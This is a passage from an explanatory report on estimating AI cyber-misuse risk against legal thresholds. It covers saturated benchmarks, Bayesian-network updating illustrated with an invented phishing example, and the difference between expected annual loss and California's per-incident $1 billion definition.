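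Fast progress can also make a risk model's benchmark too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it attempted, so a risk model that uses Cybench as an input can't distinguish Mythos Preview from a stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers would need to switch to a harder benchmark and ask the experts for new estimates.

### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Murray and colleagues arranged their factors as a Bayesian network, and Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool for setting thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the ones it affects. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts with arrows pointing to it. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

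Jackson and colleagues object that current thresholds often rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. A developer can use a network to combine test results with reports of real misuse and information about defences. The researchers illustrate this approach with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim and increase their number, but it can also help detect them.

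In a small invented network, for example, the one uncertain ability is writing convincing personal messages, and the developer starts out 50% confident that its model has it. These messages get past filters 40% of the time and deceive 10% of the people who receive them, so 4% succeed. Ordinary messages get past filters 20% of the time and deceive 4% of recipients, so 0.8% succeed. The developer then runs a test that models with the ability pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 20% of the time.

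| Evidence | Probability that the model has the ability | Chance that a message succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 2.4% |
| The model fails | 11% | 1.2% |
| The model passes | 82% | 3.4% |
| The model passes, and better filters stop 90% of all messages | 82% | 0.9% |

With a fixed limit on a benchmark score, like the ones Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed, the test result alone would decide whether the risk is significant. In the network, the result only shifts the estimate, by an amount that depends on how well the test separates models with the ability from those without it. If 60% of models without the ability also passed, a pass would raise the chance of success only from 2.4% to about 2.7%. The last row shows that the risk can fall below its starting point if defences improve, even though the model is probably dangerous.

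Using the network still requires judgement, because somebody has to supply every probability in its tables. It can also mislead if it lacks an important arrow. The invented network assumes that the better filters keep working, but attackers would test their messages against them and adapt. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that these networks have important limitations, and they don't propose a single threshold. A developer could use a network to estimate the risk, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

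### An annual sum and a limit per incident

The risk models of Murray and colleagues measure risk as expected economic damage per year, whereas California's definition concerns a single incident, so neither figure can substitute for the other. Forty attacks that cost $50 million each add up to $2 billion in a year, twice California's $1 billion threshold, but no single attack comes near it. A 1% annual chance of a $5 billion attack adds only $50 million to the expected annual loss, although that attack would be five times the threshold.

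To apply the legal definition, a developer needs to know how often a single attack would cost more than $1 billion. In the invented example, suppose one in 1,000 successful attacks costs that much, and the average loss of $50 million already includes those attacks.

| | Successes a year | Share costing over $1 billion | Expected annual loss | Chance of at least one such attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
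| Without the model | 4 | 0.1% | $200 million | 0.4% |
| The model raises the success rate | 6 | 0.1% | $300 million | 0.6% |
| It also helps attackers reach very large targets | 6 | 0.5% | $347 million | 3.0% |

The last row assumes that another 0.4% of the successes cost $2 billion each instead of the usual $50 million. This raises the expected annual loss by only 16% over the row above, but makes an attack above the legal limit five times as likely. A developer who looked only at the expected annual loss would consider the first effect of the model much more important than the second, but the second matters more under the legal definition.

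Rare, very large attacks are the hardest to estimate because there are few past cases to learn from. An expert who can judge the usual cost of ransomware may have little basis for deciding whether one attack in 1,000 or one in 10,000 would exceed $1 billion. Choosing one figure over the other changes the estimated chance of exceeding that limit tenfold.

It may also be unclear what counts as a single incident. If an attacker uses one flaw against 100 companies and each loses $20 million, the total is $2 billion. A court might treat this as one incident because the attacker and the flaw were the same, or as 100 because each company was broken into separately. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open the related question of whether to treat help for many novices who each do a little damage the same way as help for one group that carries out a huge attack.

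An annual sum in dollars also leaves out deaths and injuries. An attack that shuts down a hospital for a week might cost far less than $1 billion and still kill patients, so a developer needs a separate estimate of deaths and injuries, the other half of the legal definition. Even with both estimates, the developer would have to decide whether a 3% annual chance makes the risk "material", because California's law does not specify how likely the harm must be.
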